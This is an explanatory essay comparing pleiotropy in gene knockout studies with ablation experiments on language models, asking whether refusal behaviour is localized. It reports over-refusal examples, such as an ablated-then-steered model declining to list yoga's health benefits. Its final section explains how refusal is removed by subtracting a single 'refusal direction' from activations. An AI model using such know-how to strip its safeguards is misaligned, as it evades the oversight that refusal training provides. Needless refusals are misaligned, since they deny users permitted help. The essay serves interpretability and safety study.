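# Whether safety behaviour in language models is localized or pleiotropic: what gene knockout research suggests

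## Localization, pleiotropy and the parts of a language model

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline certain requests, like those for help building a weapon. Researchers can switch off one part of a model and run it again on the same requests to see whether it still declines. Sometimes it no longer does, but it is harder to establish what else has changed. The model might be otherwise the same as before. It might also have lost the ability to tell dangerous requests from safe ones, begun to give reckless advice on ordinary subjects, or become slightly worse at everything.

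If a language model has a separate part for refusal, anyone with a copy of the model could remove that part and keep the model's other abilities, and a developer could inspect or reinforce it without affecting anything else. Both are harder if refusal shares its parts with other behaviour. Geneticists have worked on a similar problem for more than a century, and interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks compute their outputs, have borrowed some vocabulary from genetics.

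### Genes, traits and knockouts

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell uses as instructions for making a product, usually a protein. A trait, or phenotype, is a measurable property of an organism, such as height, coat colour or blood cholesterol level. Geneticists find out what a gene does by disabling it completely and comparing the altered organism with an unaltered one. *Knockout*, a glossary entry from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), defines a knockout as the use of genetic engineering to remove or inactivate one or more specific genes. Much of this work uses mice. NHGRI explains that because people share many genes with mice, the characteristics of a knockout mouse give clues to what a similar human gene does.

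Often more than one trait changes, and geneticists then call the gene pleiotropic. The number of traits it affects is its degree of pleiotropy. *Alleles of a gene differ in pleiotropy* uses the classic case, phenylketonuria, as its opening example. In this human disease, a defect in a single gene produces symptoms ranging from lighter skin to mental disorders.

The degree of pleiotropy depends heavily on which traits researchers measure. *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics* notes that "a phenotype unmeasured is a phenotype uncounted". The degree also depends on how researchers separate one trait from another, and *The Effect of Developmental Pleiotropy on the Evolution of Insect Immune Genes* points out that biologists in different fields do this differently. Some count the proteins a gene's product binds to, others the tissues in which the gene is active. Both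 problems carry over to language models, where "refusing" could be one trait or a dozen, depending on whether refusals involving weapons, drugs and insults are counted separately.

### The removable parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list for each token is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so later layers can use what earlier layers added.

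Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP works on one token at a time and is made up of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the residual stream and writes a fixed pattern back in proportion to that number. Both the attention heads and the MLP are built from weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards.

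A direction combines many of the numbers in a token's list in fixed proportions. If the list holds 5,000 numbers, it is a point in a space of 5,000 dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space. How far the point lies along the line may track some property of the text, such as whether it is in French. The best-known direction in safety research is the refusal direction, which researchers compute from a model's activity on harmful and harmless requests.

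Ablation means removing or neutralizing one of these parts to see what depends on it. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) calls this a knockout and describes the usual method, which is to replace the component's activation with zero, or with its average over some reference inputs, and leave every other computation as it was.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) removed attention heads one at a time from small transformers, more than 50,000 removals in all, and measured how the models' predictions changed. In an appendix, they describe the method as "loosely similar" to a genetic knockout.

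### Refusal and harmlessness

Refusal is the narrow behaviour of declining a request, usually in recognizable wording. Harmlessness is the wider tendency not to cause harm. A model that declines to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer process is refusing without making anyone safer, which researchers call over-refusal. A model can also cause harm when refusal isn't at issue, for example by confidently giving the wrong dose of a drug or deleting a user's files while tidying a folder.

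Harmlessness also seems to draw on several abilities. The model has to detect that a request is dangerous, represent what an answer could lead to, and use this information in writing its response. It could then refuse, answer only the safe part of the question, or add a warning. An experiment that counts refusals therefore measures only one output of this process. If an ablation reduces the count to zero, the model's internal activity may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones as clearly as before.

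### Counting components and counting behaviours

A behaviour such as refusal can be localized in a highly pleiotropic component. Both properties can be read from a chart with a row for each component of a model and a column for each measured behaviour. A cell contains a 1 if removing the component changes the behaviour by more than an agreed amount, and a 0 otherwise. The sum of the refusal column is the number of components that refusal needs, and the smaller it is, the more localized refusal is. The sum of a row is the number of behaviours its component affects, which measures pleiotropy. Even if the refusal column contains only one 1, the row for that component can contain many.

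Genetics has examples of all four combinations.

| | Components that affect little else | Components that affect many other traits |
|---|---|---|
| **Trait needs one component** | Normal red-green colour vision and the gene for the green-sensitive pigment of the eye. A man without a working copy confuses some colours and is otherwise unaffected. | Breaking down the nutrient phenylalanine. It depends on the gene that is defective in phenylketonuria, and losing that gene also affects the skin and the brain. |
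| **Trait needs many components** | Vision in dim light. It needs a chain of proteins, several of which do their work almost entirely in the eye's rod cells. | Height. It depends on a very large number of genetic variants, many of which also affect other traits. |

The entry for height is based on *HOPS*, which scored human genetic variants for pleiotropy and compared the scores with 82 traits and diseases. Height, body mass index, cholesterol and schizophrenia were among the traits most strongly linked to pleiotropic variants. All four are highly polygenic, meaning that many variants contribute to each.

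Refusal could fall in any of the four cells. If removing a single part of the model ended refusal and changed nothing else, refusal would belong with colour vision. If the removal also damaged, say, the model's grasp of instructions, refusal would belong with phenylalanine. A researcher who measured only refusals could not tell these two cases apart.

Some components of transformers have several jobs. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. After "Mr Dursley" has appeared once, for example, a second "Mr" makes "Dursley" more likely. When Olsson and colleagues removed these heads from small models without MLPs, the models lost almost all in-context learning, meaning the improvement in predictions as a model reads further into a text. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found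 heads that met the same copying definition and also did other things. One lined up sentences across English, French and German. Another picked out earlier examples of the right category in an invented sorting task, with about 65% of its attention in the correct places. They did not remove any heads from the large model. They inferred these roles from where the heads attend and what they add to the output, which is weaker evidence than a knockout.

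Which cell a behaviour falls in also depends on what counts as one component. In *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, Nordfors (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with about 1.1 million neurons, to name both the abstract pattern in a text (such as a tipping point) and the text's subject. Silencing one set of neurons made the model get the pattern wrong but still name the subject, and silencing a different set did the reverse, a result known as a double dissociation. Silencing at least as many neurons at random did not change the answers. Yet each set held 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, and the vast majority of neurons contributed to several patterns and subjects. Recognizing a tipping point therefore looks like height if each neuron counts as a component, but like colour vision if each set does.

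Some of this sharing follows from arithmetic. The 1s in the chart have the same total whether they are added by row or by column, so if there are *K* components and *B* behaviours, and each behaviour needs *n* components on average, then each component affects *nB/K* behaviours on average. Each of Nordfors's sets contains about 4% of the neurons, so around 25 sets would fill the model with no overlap. With 100 sets, the average neuron would belong to four. *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics* makes the same argument for genomes, since an experimenter could define an unlimited number of traits for a finite number of genes.

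*Model Medicine* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that every weight takes part equally in every computation, which would fill the chart with 1s. On that view, training a model further on medical questions also changes its safety training, much as a gene therapy aimed at one enzyme might accidentally alter the HOX genes that lay out an embryo's body. The worry about side effects is reasonable, but the premise looks too strong. If every part mattered equally to everything, Nordfors's random sets should have done about as much damage as the chosen ones.

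Nordfors's evidence is also limited. Nordfors presents fourteen texts as demonstrations, but reports no overall success rate and doesn't explain how the neurons were selected. The scoring may also have missed some damage. With the tipping-point neurons silenced, the model labelled a passage on collapsing ecosystems "Ecological Nonsense" and said its terms don't exist in real ecology, but this answer was scored as naming the subject correctly.

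### Direct, mediated and spurious pleiotropy

When removing one component changes two behaviours, the reason matters as much as the number of behaviours changed. *Leveraging pleiotropy for the improved treatment of psychiatric disorders* (Woodward, Thorp and colleagues, 2024) separates three explanations for pleiotropy.

In direct pleiotropy, also called biological or horizontal pleiotropy, a gene affects two traits by separate routes. The effects can go in opposite directions. Hackinger and Zeggini (2017), in *Statistical methods to detect pleiotropy in human complex traits*, mention a variant in the gene *TCF2* that is associated with a higher risk of prostate cancer and a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. In a language model, direct pleiotropy would mean, for example, that one later layer uses a head's output to produce a refusal while another uses the same output to keep track of who is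 speaking. If the head were removed, restoring refusal by some other means would not fix the model's confusion about speakers.

Mediated (or vertical) pleiotropy means that a gene changes one trait and that trait changes another. The standard example is low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol and heart disease. The gene *PCSK9* makes a protein that slows the liver's removal of LDL from the blood, and some people are born with a faulty version, which acts as a kind of natural knockout. *Hypocholesterolemia in liver and cardiovascular disease* describes a US population study that followed such carriers for 15 years. African American carriers had 28% less LDL on average and an 88% lower risk of coronary heart disease, though the risk estimate is imprecise (the confidence interval runs from a 19% to a 98% reduction). European American carriers, who mostly had a different variant, had 15% less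 LDL and a 47% lower risk. The usual explanation is that the gene affects the heart through cholesterol.

One way to check this is to hold the first trait fixed in the analysis. Hackinger and Zeggini note that a mediated association with the second trait then disappears. Another way is to use many genes at once. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes from Genome-Wide Association Study* takes eight variants that influence LDL cholesterol and divides each one's effect on heart disease by its effect on LDL. If LDL itself drives the disease, the eight ratios should roughly agree, even if the genes otherwise do different things, and a variant that also affects the disease by another route should stand out.

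Mediated pleiotropy in a language model is easy to mistake for something more alarming. Suppose an ablation ends refusal, and the model's average output then scores as more toxic. The score could rise simply because the model now gives harmful answers to requests it used to decline. A first check would be to compare the two versions only on prompts that neither declines, where a purely mediated difference should vanish. Refusal can also be the trait that is affected indirectly. An ablation might weaken the model's recognition of harm, and refusals might fall only because the model no longer detects the harm that would trigger them.

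Spurious pleiotropy is an apparent second effect that the method of study creates. In genetics, two variants that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited as a pair, so a marker near both can seem to influence two traits even though each trait has its own cause. Misdiagnosis has a similar result, because patients with one illness are counted as having another. Both have plausible counterparts in models. Two directions that are not at right angles overlap, so subtracting one removes part of the other. And an automatic scorer that looks for apologies to detect refusals will record gibberish as compliance.

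Olsson and colleagues found an artefact of this sort. Removing most heads other than induction heads appeared to increase in-context learning, even though those heads had not been suppressing it. They measured in-context learning as the gap between a model's error early in a text and its error later on. The removals damaged ordinary prediction, which left more tokens for in-context learning to get right, so the gap widened.

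### Where the comparison with genes fails

A gene has a physical location with a beginning and an end, and it passes from parent to child. Inheritance also shuffles variants at random, which the LDL analysis relies on to separate causes from coincidences. Model components are not inherited this way. Training adjusts the weights together, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude that networks do not naturally divide into their architectural components, since single neurons and single heads both respond to several kinds of features. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) also argues that what researchers call "the" feature for a concept is often several representations working together or in turn. A researcher who deletes a neuron therefore knows exactly which numbers were removed but may have little idea what function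 they served.

The difficulty is greater with directions, because the researcher chooses them. There are infinitely many to choose from, and a different collection of example requests gives a somewhat different one. The finding that refusal depends on one direction therefore partly reflects the search, which set out to find a single direction. It is still a real finding if removing that direction stops the model from refusing, since removing a single direction might not have been enough. Nordfors prefers neurons because they are the model's own units, but researchers still have to decide which 40,000 of them to group as a set.

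The other large difference favours researchers who study models. An ordinary knockout mouse develops without the gene, and its body adjusts as it grows. Geneticists can narrow this difference by switching a gene off only in adulthood or only in one tissue, but they cannot restore the gene and recover the identical mouse. A researcher can ablate a component while the model runs, leave the stored weights unchanged and use the original model for the next prompt. Each model can therefore serve as its own control for any number of single and combined removals. Sharkey and colleagues describe this level of access and control as impossible in biological systems.

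Ablating parts of a language model allows experiments that have no close equivalent in genetics. In the ablations that Olsson and colleagues mainly report, they ran the model once and recorded where every head attended. They then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and all the others forced to attend to the same places as before. The removal could therefore change what later heads copied but not where they looked. Separating direct effects from mediated ones requires this kind of control over the routes by which a head influences the rest of the model. However, the model was trained with the head in place, so the experiment shows what the finished model relies on. If the head had been missing during training, the model might well have learned the same behaviour using other parts.

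## What gene knockouts have shown about pleiotropy

Geneticists have knocked out thousands of mouse genes one at a time and put each line of mice through much the same tests. These surveys show how many traits a typical gene affects, and how strongly that number depends on choices researchers make before they have any results.

### Counting traits in knockout mice

The International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium (IMPC), a collaboration between laboratories in several countries, is working to knock out every mouse gene. It runs the same broad set of tests on every knockout line, regardless of what the gene is thought to do. According to Muñoz-Fuentes, Haselimashhadi and colleagues (2021), in *Pleiotropy data resource as a primer for investigating co-morbidities/multi-morbidities*, the IMPC usually examines 7 male and 7 female knockout mice per line and takes about 153 measurements from each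 mouse, such as the length of the shin bone or how well the heart pumps. A trait counts as changed if the knockout mice differ from normal mice at a significance level of 0.0001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

This threshold is 500 times stricter than the usual 0.05 because the IMPC measures so many traits. At 0.05, a gene with no effects would appear to change seven or eight of the 153 traits. At 0.0001, only about one such gene in 65 would appear to change any. But the stricter threshold also misses smaller effects. By a rough calculation, with 14 knockout mice and a very large group of normal ones, a gene has to shift a trait by about one standard deviation (a measure of how much normal mice differ from each other) to have an even chance of passing. A gene that shifted ten traits by half as much would usually appear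 to affect none.

By May 2021 the IMPC had finished or begun testing lines for 7,590 genes. Of these, 1,491 affected one trait and 4,862 (64%) affected two or more. Muñoz-Fuentes and colleagues give the second figure as 77% because they count only the 6,353 genes that affected at least one trait. The other 1,237 genes had no recorded trait, but only 457 of them had gone through 13 or more test procedures, the minimum that Muñoz-Fuentes and colleagues set for concluding that a gene probably has no effect.

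Two later counts use the same project's data and the same threshold. Powell, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *Genic constraint against nonsynonymous variation across the mouse genome*, analysed 3,268 knockouts. Ibarra-Soria, Webb and Mulley (2026), in *Large-scale mouse mutagenesis identifies novel genes affecting vertebral anatomy*, used the May 2023 release, which covers 8,539 genes.

| | Genes | No trait | One trait | Two or more | Two or more, as share of all genes | Two or more, as share of genes with any trait |
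|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muñoz-Fuentes and colleagues | 7,590 | 1,237 | 1,491 | 4,862 | 64% | 77% |
| Powell and colleagues | 3,268 | 368 | 633 | 2,267 | 69% | 78% |
| Ibarra-Soria and colleagues | 8,539 | 1,460 | 1,282 | 5,797 | 68% | 82% |

So one could correctly report the share of pleiotropic genes in this project as anywhere from 64% to 82%. An ablation study that reports only on the components whose removal changed something has the same leeway. The typical gene is also less pleiotropic than these percentages might suggest. In the May 2023 release, the median gene affected three traits and the average was 4.43, although one gene affected 77.

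*International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium Portal* reports 2025 totals of 9,277 genes and 113,803 significant phenotypes, without a breakdown by gene. The May 2023 release had nearly 60,000 significant results. The number of genes grew by 9% while the number of results almost doubled, so most of the new results must concern genes that were already in the collection. Either the IMPC ran more tests on those genes or it changed how it counts results.

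The IMPC's main tests disrupt some of the most important genes less than the rest. For 24% of the genes in the 2021 count, no mice survived with both copies disabled, so the IMPC runs its main tests on mice that still have one working copy. These mice generally show fewer changes.

Even so, the counts seem to reflect real differences between genes. Powell and colleagues compared the counts with the DNA of wild mice and found that the more traits a gene's knockout changed, the fewer protein-altering variants the gene carried relative to the number expected by chance (a rank correlation of 0.64). This suggests that natural selection removes such variants. The relationship held when they counted only broad categories of traits, so it does not arise from counting closely related measurements separately.

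### Yeast, worms and modules

Wang, Liao and Zhang (2010) compared gene knockout data from yeast, nematode worms and mice. According to the summary in *Alleles of a gene differ in pleiotropy*, disabling a gene changed on average 8% of the measured traits in yeast, 10% in worms and 3% in mice. *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy* (Zhang, 2023) reviews the same work and gives medians, which are mostly lower. The median yeast gene changed 7 of 279 features of cell shape, and the median mouse gene changed 6 of 308 traits. Averages tend to be higher because the distribution is L-shaped, with most genes affecting few traits and a few genes affecting a great many.

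Wang and colleagues also found that the affected traits came in groups. They linked each gene to every trait it changed, then shuffled the links to see how the network would look if genes affected traits at random, keeping the number of links for each gene and each trait the same. In all five of their data sets, the real network was at least 34 standard deviations more clustered than the shuffled ones. Geneticists call this pattern, in which a gene affects several traits but most of them belong to the same functional group, modular pleiotropy.

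In *Systematic Analysis of Pleiotropy in C. elegans Early Embryogenesis*, Zou, Sriswasdi and colleagues (2008) studied worm embryos using RNA interference, which lowers a gene's output without deleting the gene. They found extensive pleiotropy and a small group of highly pleiotropic genes, which they suggest connect partly overlapping modules.

For a language model, how the affected behaviours are grouped may matter more than how many there are. Suppose removing a component changes how the model answers requests about weapons, drugs and insults. These three behaviours plausibly form one module, so a developer could still treat refusal as a separate part of the model. That would be much harder if removing the component changed three unrelated behaviours, such as refusals, arithmetic and French.

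The yeast results are less settled than the L shape suggests. According to Paaby and Rockman (2013), in *The many faces of pleiotropy*, different groups have drawn opposite conclusions from the same screens. One screen measured 254 features of cell shape in 4,718 strains, each missing one gene. More than a third of the strains differed from normal in two or more features, which the researchers who ran the screen took as evidence of widespread pleiotropy. Wang and colleagues' median of seven features, which excludes genes that affected no trait, comes from similar data but supports the view that pleiotropy is limited.

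A second yeast screen measured growth in 21 environments, and only 5% of strains showed an effect in three or more. But this screen counted only differences between a strain's growth in an environment and its growth under normal conditions. A strain that grew slowly everywhere therefore scored zero, while one that grew slowly everywhere except under normal conditions scored as highly pleiotropic. An ablation study could make the same mistake by adjusting each behaviour's score for the model's overall performance, which would hide damage that affects all behaviours.

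Both screens also left out the 1,105 genes in the deletion collection that yeast cannot live without. Paaby and Rockman argue that these genes are as pleiotropic as a gene can be, since a dead cell differs from a living one in every trait. Adding them changes the distribution from L-shaped to U-shaped, with many genes that affect almost no traits, many that affect every trait and few in between. They matter for estimating how many genes a cell relies on, but a dead cell gives no information about which traits a gene would influence separately. Similarly, an ablation that leaves a model producing gibberish changes its score on every test but provides very little information about refusal.

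### Traits, thresholds and conditions

There is no natural unit for counting traits. Zhang notes that a tree's height and twice its height are obviously one trait, but that people will disagree about whether the lengths of a person's left arm and left leg are one trait or two. Researchers usually count everything they measured and drop only perfect duplicates. Classification adds more duplicates. For example, the IMPC files an enlarged heart under both the cardiovascular system and body size. Because of overlaps like this, 139 of the genes with a single trait in the 2021 count appeared to affect two or three bodily systems.

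The way researchers group traits can change their estimate of how common pleiotropy is by about tenfold. *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits* (Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two analyses of the UK Biobank, a large database of British volunteers' health and DNA. The first treated broad domains of traits as separate and found signs of pleiotropy in more than half of the human genome. The second, from Barbitoff's own group, merged traits that tend to occur together and found signs of it in 5.4%. Both analyses used statistical associations rather than knockouts, but knockout studies face the same counting problem. Barbitoff and colleagues also compared how pleiotropic the same genes were in different databases. The correlation was only 0.26 between human inherited diseases and mouse mutants, and there was no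 significant correlation between human inherited diseases and the UK Biobank. A gene's degree of pleiotropy therefore appears to depend largely on which traits are listed.

Thresholds have a comparable effect, as two yeast projects together show. Turco, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome*, collected 14,495 published screens of baker's yeast and called an effect strong if a strain lay more than three standard deviations from the most typical strain. Genes had a strong effect in a mean of 1.8% of screens and a median of 0.6%. Rodríguez-López, Bordin and colleagues (2023), in *Broad functional profiling of fission yeast proteins using phenomics and machine learning*, grew deletion strains of fission yeast under 131 conditions. For most conditions, they counted any difference in growth of 10% or more. Their strains typically showed an effect in about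 30 conditions, or 23%. Much of this gap probably comes from the cutoffs, though the species and conditions also differ.

Turco and colleagues also report that virtually every gene has a strong effect in at least one screen, which they take as support for the idea that no gene is truly dispensable. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some strong effects would appear by chance. If scores followed a bell curve, 0.27% would lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, so a gene with no function would show about 20 strong effects across the roughly 7,700 screens that measured growth.

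A threshold can also make two groups look different when they are not. Ibarra-Soria and colleagues found 204 genes whose loss altered the spine. Of these, 53 passed the threshold only in male mice and 34 only in females, but when the researchers tested directly for a difference between the sexes, no gene passed. An effect can fall just above the threshold in one group and just below it in the other. Similarly, a researcher who finds a significant drop in refusals but no significant drop in arithmetic has to test whether the two drops differ.

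Finally, the count depends on the experimental conditions. In the two standard growth media that Rodríguez-López and colleagues used, at most 34% of their strains grew faster or slower than normal. Across all conditions, 99.6% did so at least once. They cite similar figures for baker's yeast, 34% under a standard condition and 97% under some chemical or environmental stress. Part of the rise must be noise, because they ran only four repeats in most conditions and did not apply a significance test there. But some of the contrasts are too large for noise alone to explain. Hydrogen peroxide slowed 495 strains at a low dose and 220 at a high dose, and only 96 strains were in both groups, so sensitivity to hydrogen peroxide is hardly a single trait. A component of a language model could likewise seem to have no effect on short, polite questions in English but matter in long conversations or in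 other languages.

Links between traits can also change with conditions. Geiler-Samerotte, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping*, photographed hundreds of thousands of yeast cells. They reasoned that genetically identical cells still vary a little, so if larger cells in such a population also have larger nuclei, the two traits must be linked even without a genetic difference. A gene that changes both traits might then act through that link, which would make its pleiotropy mediated. They found both mediated and direct pleiotropy, and that drugs, mutations and a cell's stage of division altered the links. A genetic change influenced few traits in any one setting but could influence more across many settings.

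Zhang disagrees with the method, arguing that a general relationship between two traits does not show how a particular mutation affects both. For example, high blood pressure may shorten life, but a given mutation may raise blood pressure and shorten life by separate routes. The objection seems right, and it applies equally to models. If refusals and warnings tend to appear on the same prompts, we have reason to suspect that an ablation affects one through the other, but only an experiment on that ablation can confirm it.

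### Is pleiotropy widespread or restricted?

Some biologists hold that pleiotropy is universal, meaning that every gene affects every trait, if only slightly. They argue mainly that a cell is a single network whose genes all draw on the same building blocks and protein-making machinery, so changing one gene must alter the activity of all the others to some extent. Defenders of modular pleiotropy point to the low counts and the clustering. Barbitoff and colleagues say that recent studies favour the modular view.

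Low counts are weak evidence against universal pleiotropy, though, because most effects could be too small to detect. Zhang objects that no result could refute the theory, since its defenders can always blame an absent effect on a weak experiment. Zhang also argues that if every gene affected every trait, it would be pointless to say that a gene affects a trait. Paaby and Rockman think that the strongest version can be "both true and inconsequential", and propose testing a weaker one, in which any mutation can affect any trait by an amount that may be zero. This version predicts a particular distribution of effect sizes, which researchers can compare with the distribution that modules would produce.

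In *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics*, Paaby and Gibson argue that the disagreement is about whether small effects matter biologically. One standard is whether natural selection can act on them. Zhang calculates that if a 1% change in a trait alters an organism's reproductive success by 0.1%, and the population has an effective size of a million, selection can act on a change in the trait of just 0.001%. Almost no laboratory measurement could detect a change that small.

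The problem is plainer in language models, because a researcher can compute a model's output probabilities to many decimal places, and removing almost any component will shift nearly all of them slightly. Universal pleiotropy is therefore close to true of language models, but knowing this is almost useless. Researchers have to decide how large a change must be before it counts, and they have no equivalent of natural selection to settle it. Reporting the sizes of the effects as well as their number would partly address this. Zhang notes that in yeast, the effects of a deletion on the features of cell shape are spread around zero in roughly a bell curve, and suggests using the width of that curve as a measure of pleiotropy, since it should depend less on how sensitive the measurements are.

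### Weakening a gene by degrees

Most harmful variants in nature only reduce a gene's function. In *Alleles of a gene differ in pleiotropy*, Alzoubi, Desouki and Lercher simulated the metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli* and of baker's yeast to compare the effects of such variants with those of a full knockout. They calculated how much material flows through each chemical reaction when the cell grows as fast as it can. They then capped the reactions that need a particular gene, and lowered the cap from 100% of the normal flow to zero in steps of half a percentage point. At each step they counted how many essential products, out of 50 in *E. coli* and 35 in yeast, the cell could no longer make at the full rate. A simulation has no measurement error, so they could count a loss as small as 0.01%.

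More than three quarters of the genes affected no products in the one growth medium that Alzoubi and colleagues simulated. Most of the rest were pleiotropic. Only 18% of them in *E. coli* and 5% in yeast affected exactly one product when fully disabled, while 11% and 18% affected every product. The average knockout among these genes affected 10.0 products in *E. coli* and 12.1 in yeast. These figures are a worst case because the simulated cells could not reroute material. When the researchers allowed rerouting, the averages fell to 4.6 and 9.3.

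For most genes, the number of affected products rose in steps as the cap on the reaction was lowered, with an average of 11.6 steps in *E. coli* and 12.6 in yeast. Suppose, for example, that a reaction normally runs at 100 units, and that making product A at full rate needs 90 of them, product B 40 and product C 5. Capping the reaction at 80 units affects only A. Capping it at 30 also affects B, and C is affected only when the cap falls below 5. A full knockout would therefore affect all three products, even though a mild fault in the same gene affects only one.

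The same pattern appears in medicine. Alzoubi and colleagues mention the human gene *SOX9*, in which some small-effect mutations cause minor skeletal malformations, while large-effect mutations can also cause sex reversal. A mutation can also affect some of a gene's functions without affecting others. Paaby and Rockman give the example of *pitx-1*, a gene that stickleback fish need to survive. Some sticklebacks carry a mutation in it that shrinks the pelvis but leaves the gene's vital functions intact.

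A full knockout thus shows the most that a gene can affect, and overstates what a smaller or more precise change would do. Similarly, if completely deleting a component of a language model changes both refusal and other behaviours, that does not show that they are inseparable. If refusal falls well before anything else as the component is gradually weakened, refusal can be reduced to some extent while the other behaviours stay mostly intact. If everything declines at the same rate, the case for a shared mechanism is stronger. For about 20% of the *E. coli* genes that affected any product, and 8% of those in yeast, even a slight weakening affected as many products as the full knockout, which roughly matches this second pattern.

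### One function or several

A gene can have many effects without having many functions. The *E. coli* gene *purB* makes an enzyme that carries out two different reactions, and disabling it reduced 18 products in a simulation by Alzoubi and colleagues. Blocking only one reaction reduced 16 products, and blocking only the other reduced 10, so at least eight products must depend on both. The first reaction alone accounts for nearly all of the gene's pleiotropy. This pattern was typical, and across all genes the single most important reaction accounted for over 97% of the effects.

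Experiments on real yeast gave similar results. Zhang describes earlier work which found that genes affecting growth in more environments take part in more biological processes than other genes, but do not have more molecular functions. For example, the enzyme made by *HIS7* has one function, which the cell needs to make both the amino acid histidine and purines, which are components of DNA. This is still direct pleiotropy, because when the gene is knocked out, the shortage of histidine does not cause the shortage of purines. Likewise, removing a component of a language model could change refusal and three other behaviours even if the component has only one function.

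### Supplying what the knockout took away

Many reactions consume the same few helper molecules, such as ATP, which carries energy, and NADPH, which supplies electrons. If a disabled gene helps to produce ATP, products that have nothing else in common may all run short. Alzoubi and colleagues tested this by giving the simulated cells an unlimited supply of such molecules and repeating the knockouts. This time, 87% of the pleiotropic genes in yeast and 55% in *E. coli* affected fewer products. In yeast, unlimited ATP alone was enough to reduce the number of affected products for more than half of the pleiotropic genes.

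These percentages count every gene that lost any pleiotropy, however little. Free NADPH reduced the average number of affected products only from 12.1 to 11.1 in yeast and from 10.0 to 9.9 in *E. coli*, so any one molecule may explain only a little of the pleiotropy. The shared molecules may still explain why these networks are less modular than others. These networks were 9 and 5 standard deviations more clustered than shuffled networks, compared with the median of 37 that Wang and colleagues found for other kinds of traits.

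Turco and colleagues found that baker's yeast strains unable to make the amino acid tryptophan were sensitive to a very wide range of chemicals. Together, the genes for making tryptophan and the compound it comes from protect yeast against 1,138 substances. Strains that cannot make other amino acids, such as lysine or arginine, did not show this broad sensitivity. Turco and colleagues suspect that many of these chemicals interfere with the cell's uptake of tryptophan from its surroundings, which is harmless unless the cell has no other source. Nearly all of the sensitivities could come from this one shortage, even though they would appear as more than a thousand separate effects on a list of traits.

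Turco and colleagues found that deleting a little-known yeast gene, *YHR045W*, made yeast sensitive to a drug that blocks the copying of DNA. Putting an intact copy back removed the sensitivity, while a copy of a nearby gene did not. This confirmed that the sensitivity came from losing *YHR045W* and not from disturbing its neighbour. Adding heme, an iron-containing molecule that several enzymes need, also removed the sensitivity, which gave a clue to how the gene acts.

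In a language model, it is more informative to leave the component out and restore only one thing it normally provides. If an ablation lowers a model's scores on ten tests, and restoring the model's ability to follow the required answer format brings eight of them back up, those eight scores fell because the model had lost that one ability.

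## Removing a single refusal direction from a model's activations

The strongest claim that refusal is localized comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found one direction in the residual stream that controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models, which came from five families and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The models kept most of their scores on standard ability tests. If this is right, refusal resembles red-green colour vision, which needs one gene that affects little else.

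### Computing and removing the direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual stream after the model had read the instruction and before it began to answer. The refusal direction *r* is the difference between the two averages:

*r* = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

Dividing *r* by its length gives a vector *u* that points the same way and has length 1. The dot product *x · u* measures how far an activation *x* extends along this direction. Directional ablation subtracts that part:

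*x′* = *x* − (*x · u*) *u*

Suppose the residual stream held two numbers instead of thousands, with an average of (7, 1) on harmful instructions and (4, −3) on harmless ones. Then the difference *r* is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the unit vector *u* is (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request might produce the activation (9, 2). Its dot product with *u* is 9 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 7, so ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (4.8, −3.6), which is close to the harmless average. Ablation doesn't change the harmless average, because its dot product with *u* is 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0.

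In real models, harmless activations may also have a component along *u*. Ablation then changes them too, which is one way side effects can arise.

A single direction can involve many parts of the model. Arditi and colleagues subtracted the refusal direction at every layer and every token, and many attention heads and MLPs can write to it. In the smallest model, they examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction on harmful requests. Refusal may therefore depend on one component if we count directions, but on many if we count heads.

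### Refusals before and after

Arditi and colleagues then gave the models 100 new harmful requests and scored the answers for refusal and safety. The refusal score is the share of answers that contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful text, classed as safe. In Llama-3 8B, ablation lowered the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15.

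The gap between 0.01 and 0.15 means that at least 14 of the 100 answers were safe without being refusals. For example, when asked to prove that the Earth is flat, Llama-3 70B with the direction removed replied that no such evidence exists. By contrast, Qwen 72B opened one answer with a refusal phrase and then gave harmful information.

Ablation seems unlikely to have worked just by blocking the words that models use to refuse, because Llama-3 8B could still repeat one of its usual refusals when asked to after ablation.

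Arditi and colleagues also tested the converse by adding *r* to the models' activations on 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". It also described a list of present continuous verbs as illegal and unethical.

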